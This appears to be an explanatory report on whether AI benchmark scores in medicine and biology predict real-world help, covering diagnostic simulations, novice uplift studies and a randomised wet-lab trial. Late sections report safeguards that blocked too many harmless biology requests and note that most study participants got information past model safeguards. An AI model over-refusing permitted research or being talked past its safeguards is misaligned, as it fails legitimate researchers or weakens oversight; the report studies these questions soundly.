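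A reply's score is the points it earns, minus any deductions, divided by the most it could earn. Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for urging emergency care and 5 for asking how suddenly a headache began, and deducts 9 for advising rest at home. A reply that urges emergency care but doesn't ask about the headache gets 7/12, or 58%. A reply that asks the question but advises rest gets −4/12, which is lower than the 0 given to a reply that does none of these things.

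HealthBench reveals differences between models that exams no longer reveal. GPT-4o scored 32% on it and OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, although both pass licensing exams easily. HealthBench Professional applies the same approach to requests that clinicians make in their work.

Both measure medical advice better than multiple-choice questions do, but they still grade only the model's reply. A reply gets the points if it includes a question about how the headache started, but no patient has to understand or answer that question, which is where the Oxford participants often failed.

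### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft tested whether a system, MAI-DxO, could collect the evidence for a diagnosis by itself. The results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

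*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the simulation. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and is struggling to get enough oxygen. It can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what each question or test would have uncovered. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work".

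Test-takers often ordered tests that the published case did not mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was unavailable, but this showed the test-taker that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight that might be problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis. A third model judges the final answer, counting it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

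MAI-DxO uses an ordinary language model to play the roles of five doctors in turn. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth monitors the cost, and a fifth checks the work for errors.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells a case from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months, with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO identified the patient's earlier gastric bypass and low fruit intake, measured vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. GPT-5 would almost certainly have named scurvy if an exam question had listed those facts together, so a lack of knowledge probably did not cause its failure here.

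The physicians worked under conditions that probably made them look worse than they are. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience typed questions into a chat window and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, because the published cases are online, and they got 20% right. The *Science* version partly addressed this problem by including physicians who could use references. They scored 36%, compared with 22% for physicians without references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

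A family doctor who meets one of these cases would normally refer the patient to a specialist, but Microsoft did not test specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a system that knows every speciality should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. MAI-DxO did outperform individual generalists, but this is little evidence of whether it would beat a hospital's usual way of handling hard cases.

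The journal's cases also include no healthy patients, so the scoring would not penalize a system that finds a serious disease in everyone. In a clinic, such a system would frighten people and send them for needless biopsies. The simulation includes the price of tests but leaves out pain, risk and waiting time. It ends at the diagnosis, so it cannot show whether patients would recover faster.

### Studies with real patients

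Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's o1 and physicians on the records of real emergency patients. They asked both for a diagnosis at three points, from arrival in the emergency department to admission to hospital, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

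These were ordinary emergency patients, so the result is more relevant to daily practice than one based on famous puzzles. But there were only 76 patients, which gives the model's figure a margin of error of about 11 points. Both sides also worked from text written by hospital staff, and a nurse had already talked to the patient and decided what to record. The patients had already been treated, so the model's answers could not affect anyone.

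In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reported a study of AI Consult, a tool that uses a model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. They compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they reported feeling better.

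The main outcome was errors in the records, which are more closely related to patients' health than an exam score is but do not measure it. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could also make their decisions look better to someone who reads only the notes. Even so, this is direct evidence that a model can improve professional work in a busy clinic.

Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel. The patients will talk to the system themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

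### Why the results point different ways

The Oxford and Microsoft studies both tested GPT-4o, and their results look contradictory. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's simulation, GPT-4o on its own correctly diagnosed 49.3% of the cases, while the best of the 21 physicians diagnosed 41%. In the Oxford study, people using GPT-4o were worse at naming relevant conditions than people using a search engine. AI Consult, which helped clinicians, also ran on GPT-4o.

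The Oxford study tests a person using a model, while Microsoft's tests a system acting alone. The Oxford participants lost information when they described the case to the model and again when they used its answers. Microsoft's study removes both losses, because its gatekeeper answers every precise question truthfully and in clinical language, and the study scores the system's own diagnosis. AI Consult avoided much of the first loss because a trained clinician had examined the patient and written the notes. It reduced the second by interrupting when something looked wrong, so the clinician did not have to know what to ask.

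Medical training alone doesn't ensure that people make full use of a model. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model by itself. How a tool fits into the work probably matters as much as who uses it.

Exam scores predicted the strong results of models working alone from accurate information, but were a poor guide to the details. The models in the Oxford study chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, even when given the full scenario. On Microsoft's cases, o3 diagnosed 78.6% correctly and GPT-4o 49.3%, a difference that nobody could have predicted from knowing only that both models passed the exams. Humanity's Last Exam would have led people to underestimate o1, which scored 8.0% on it but did better than physicians on the emergency cases.

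Another study gave 21 models 29 cases one stage at a time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities beforehand. Exam questions mostly resemble the final stage, when the evidence is complete. A doctor seeing a patient for the first time needs the list to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

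The models' exam scores did not predict how the Oxford participants would do. Doctors' exam scores do predict some patient outcomes, but every doctor in those studies had also spent years learning to question patients who leave out important information. Researchers could test whether a model has learned this too by giving the Oxford task to new volunteers and randomly assigning them either a chatbot that waits for questions or a system like MAI-DxO that conducts the interview. If the second group did much better, the chatbot's design would explain much of the failure in the Oxford study. Otherwise, the problem would lie more in how people describe symptoms and act on advice.

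## Trials of whether biology and virology scores mean real uplift

AI developers and governments also use question scores to judge how dangerous a model is. A model that can work out why a virology experiment failed could help a vaccine researcher, but it might also help someone trying to make a weapon. If the scores exaggerate that danger, companies will block useful research for little gain in safety, but they may release a dangerous model they cannot recall if they dismiss the scores too easily.

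The danger depends on uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI model than without one. A model's own score doesn't measure this, so researchers have run trials in which some people get models and others get only the web.

### How the scores enter safety decisions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two danger thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

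Three automated tests inform the judgement about the first threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two long design tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, narrowly above the notable level of 0.80. The third test gave mixed results, and Anthropic plans to retire it because the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

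Anthropic concluded from these scores and its other evidence that the model may cross the first threshold. It admits that nobody can say so with full confidence, but it applies the safeguards for that threshold, including protection against theft of the model and programs that screen conversations in real time. At this threshold, high scores help justify precautions even though no one has shown that a novice could succeed.

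The second threshold depends more on people who try the model. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, so expert opinion isn't a very consistent measure either. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. In June, Anthropic had made the same decision about Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

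Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict on the second threshold for Mythos 5.2 but wants the company to state which results would have changed it. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell how much any one score counts.

Other developers use the same question sets to support more modest claims. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of an open model built for programming, including the VCT, its companion test on human pathogens, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that includes finding faults in altered laboratory procedures. On two parts of LAB-Bench, the model did no better than open models of similar ability. This supports the claim that releasing the model adds little to what people can already download,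 because that claim requires only a comparison between models. Governments also use question scores, as the AI Security Institute did for its statement about PhD-level biology.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test now has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Beam's developers ran only the other 107 and warn readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

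Textbooks mostly describe how an experiment should go. People usually learn why one failed by working in a laboratory, where they compare a disappointing picture with others they have seen and ask colleagues. For this reason, the VCT can be regarded as closer to hands-on knowledge than the hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The VCT paper presents it as a test of practical assistance, but it is still a set of closed questions.

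The human comparison is unusually demanding for the models because it compares them with virologists working in their own sub-areas. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that in 2025 the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of these virologists. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. In a real laboratory they would have asked a colleague, so their 22% score probably understates how well a working group would do.

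Models have since moved further ahead. In Anthropic's tests with an updated version of the test software, Claude Opus 5 scored 55%, Mythos 5.1 58% and Mythos 5 59%. With the old software, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5, at 59% to 56%. Anthropic doesn't regard gaps of this size as meaningful.

The marking makes the difference between experts and models look larger than it is. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every correct one, with a single mistake earning zero. If every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one correctly with the same independent probability *q*, the expected score would be *q*⁵. An expert average of 22% would then correspond to judging 74% of the statements correctly, and Mythos 5.1's 58% to about 90%. The model is clearly better, but it isn't two and a half times as knowledgeable. Strict marking is still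 partly justified because one bad decision can ruin an experiment.

### Novices answering questions with and without models

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested whether people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments could use this ability. They used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and HLE. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the web. Another 47 people, who could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds, typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

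Participants with access could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The table gives average scores for the question sets on which models were compared with assisted novices or experts.

| Question set | Novices with web only | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
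| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% |

Overall, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a very large effect.

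Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. By the same five-statement calculation, novices with only the web judged about 55% of the VCT's statements correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while novices with models judged about 77% correctly. A novice can reach that level by copying a model's answer without understanding it, and the experts were not given one, so beating them doesn't mean the novices had become better virologists.

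Participants might have scored higher still if they had copied more from the models. Models working alone did better than assisted novices on most of the sets, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About 83% of the participants with models tried to check the answers, but a novice often can't tell a good correction from a bad one.

HLE is the main exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, while the best model scored 21.1% alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on such questions. However, they stopped collecting HLE data early because a few participants had found HLE questions posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that the novices themselves contributed to the higher score.

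The longer tasks gave mixed results. On one coding task, people averaged 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. On a long virology design task, people with models scored 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% for people without them. Much of a model's usual advantage may lie in finding the right source, and everyone doing this task had already received the key scientific paper. But some models also refused parts of the task, and the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions, so the reason for the lower score is uncertain.

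Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. This figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the safeguards work. Questions that leave out explicitly hazardous material are also less likely to trigger safeguards.

The study shows convincingly that novices can get better answers by using models, although ten people are too few to show how much this varies from person to person. But a model can do nearly all the work of answering a question. A laboratory trial avoids this problem because a person has to carry out the work.

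### The randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run by the research group Active Site in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the web, and the other 76 access to the web only.

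Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before the random assignment, four hours on how to use AI models. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find a method and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

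The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the usual safety filters, and were selected partly for their scores on the VCT and similar tests. The trial therefore came close to directly testing whether models with high biology scores help novices do lab work.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

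People with models did, however, have higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep attending.

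Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. Models therefore seem to have helped people get started and go further, even though few finished. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that model access makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is only tentative evidence, but a modest benefit still fits the data better than no effect.

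### Why better answers did not carry over to the bench

Manual skill is part of the explanation, because handling small samples and keeping them free of contamination take practice that a written answer can't supply. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

Novices also don't always know what to ask or, like the Oxford volunteers with their symptoms, which details to mention. An expert has already chosen those details in each VCT question. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although most VCT questions depend on one. But neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at growing cells.

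The models also gave bad advice. SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the results for a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, selecting the right components for a later experiment. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. However, many had requested several alternatives, and in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones and another four used the wrong method.

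That leaves 29 people whose experiment could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. If everyone who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, since people who choose correctly are probably also more careful at the bench. But it suggests that poor advice, which newer models can fix, held people back about as much as poor lab technique did.

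A large gain on questions can become a small one in the laboratory. Suppose someone succeeds only if they choose the right approach and carry it out properly, with a 40% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second. They succeed 4% of the time. If a model doubles the chance of choosing correctly to 80%, the success rate also doubles, but only to 8%. In two groups of 77 people, that is about three successes without the model and six with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

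The trial also supplied a working laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time, so it did not test whether participants could obtain them. It split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A person acting alone would face all the obstacles the trial removed, and a model's knowledge of virology is little help with some of them.

### What the null result leaves open

The trial was too small to detect an effect reliably at the success rates it found. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the web-only group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the web-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

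An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% requires about 320 people in each group by the usual formula, four times as many as took part. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant. It estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the cost of a trial this size is within the range of these question sets. Time is a harder problem than cost, because the trial took four people more than a year and leading models changed several times while they worked.

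The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and handle poorly worded requests better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. SecureBio helped make the VCT and might welcome evidence that VCT scores matter, but SecureBio's explanation is specific enough to test by repeating the trial.

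No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published yet, and the newer evidence comes mostly from exercises on paper. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Every team had a model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the gap would have been without one.

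A similar exercise tested Mythos 5.2 with larger groups. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants believed they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

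The participants' opinions are the weakest part of this evidence. In the 2025 trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs did. A control group without a model would show which impression is more accurate for Mythos 5.2.

The same system card for Mythos 5.1 also reports that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. Some plans relied on figures that turned out to be guesses. Access to a model may therefore help trained biologists more than novices. This would matter for safety because both large trials tested only novices.

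OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, with the aim of bringing tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI argues that tests that use images selected for scientific papers can leave out the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations that laboratory staff deal with every day. The new tasks are a fairer test of reasoning, although the agent still does no physical laboratory work.

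Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments on DNA and run the instruments. People built and stocked the laboratory, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in biodefence, notes that the study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work there. Laboratory work still seems to slow researchers down. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory experiments.

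### Early warning or overstated danger

The case for acting on the scores depends on how the harm from an unnecessary safeguard compares with the harm from a missing one. Suppose a safeguard does harm *C*, in lost research and inconvenience, and has probability *p* of preventing a disaster that would do harm *H*. It is worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the disaster would be 100,000 times as harmful as the safeguard, a chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of preventing it is enough. A company can also run a question set within days of finishing a model, whereas by the end of a year-long trial, people may already have been using the model for months.

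Supporters of precaution also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on people lacking them. In the 2025 trial, more than half of the web-only novices learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult. That result gives the argument some support, but the trial also offers some reassurance, because very few people in either group completed the central tasks.

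Critics, however, can point out that people have repeatedly achieved less than the scores suggested. Models that outscored nearly all virologists produced no clear gain in the trial's main outcome, and forecasters who expected the success rate to more than double were wrong. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. Anthropic's doubts about one of its own automated tests also support the critics' case.

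The VCT has also become less useful as a warning sign. Anthropic treats the experts' average as the notable level, and Mythos 5.1 scores more than two and a half times that. Once every leading model exceeds that level, the test can't show which of them needs stronger safeguards. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. Those tasks are better candidates for a warning sign, though their link to real risk is still theoretical.

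Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that can't identify faults in an experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through one, provided the model was tested fairly. A high score shows only that one obstacle to making a weapon is smaller. It is a good reason to run an uplift trial and keep safeguards in place until the results arrive, but a poor basis for estimating how many people could now make a weapon.

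Precautionary safeguards can also block harmless work, and this affects biologists most. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too many harmless ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Because Anthropic could remove so many blocks while keeping its main restrictions, the earlier safeguards had probably been much broader than the danger required.

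Restricting who gets access can reduce that burden without removing the safeguards for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. A vaccine laboratory that passes the checks can use abilities that the company withholds from the public, and the company doesn't first have to determine how much those abilities would help a novice.
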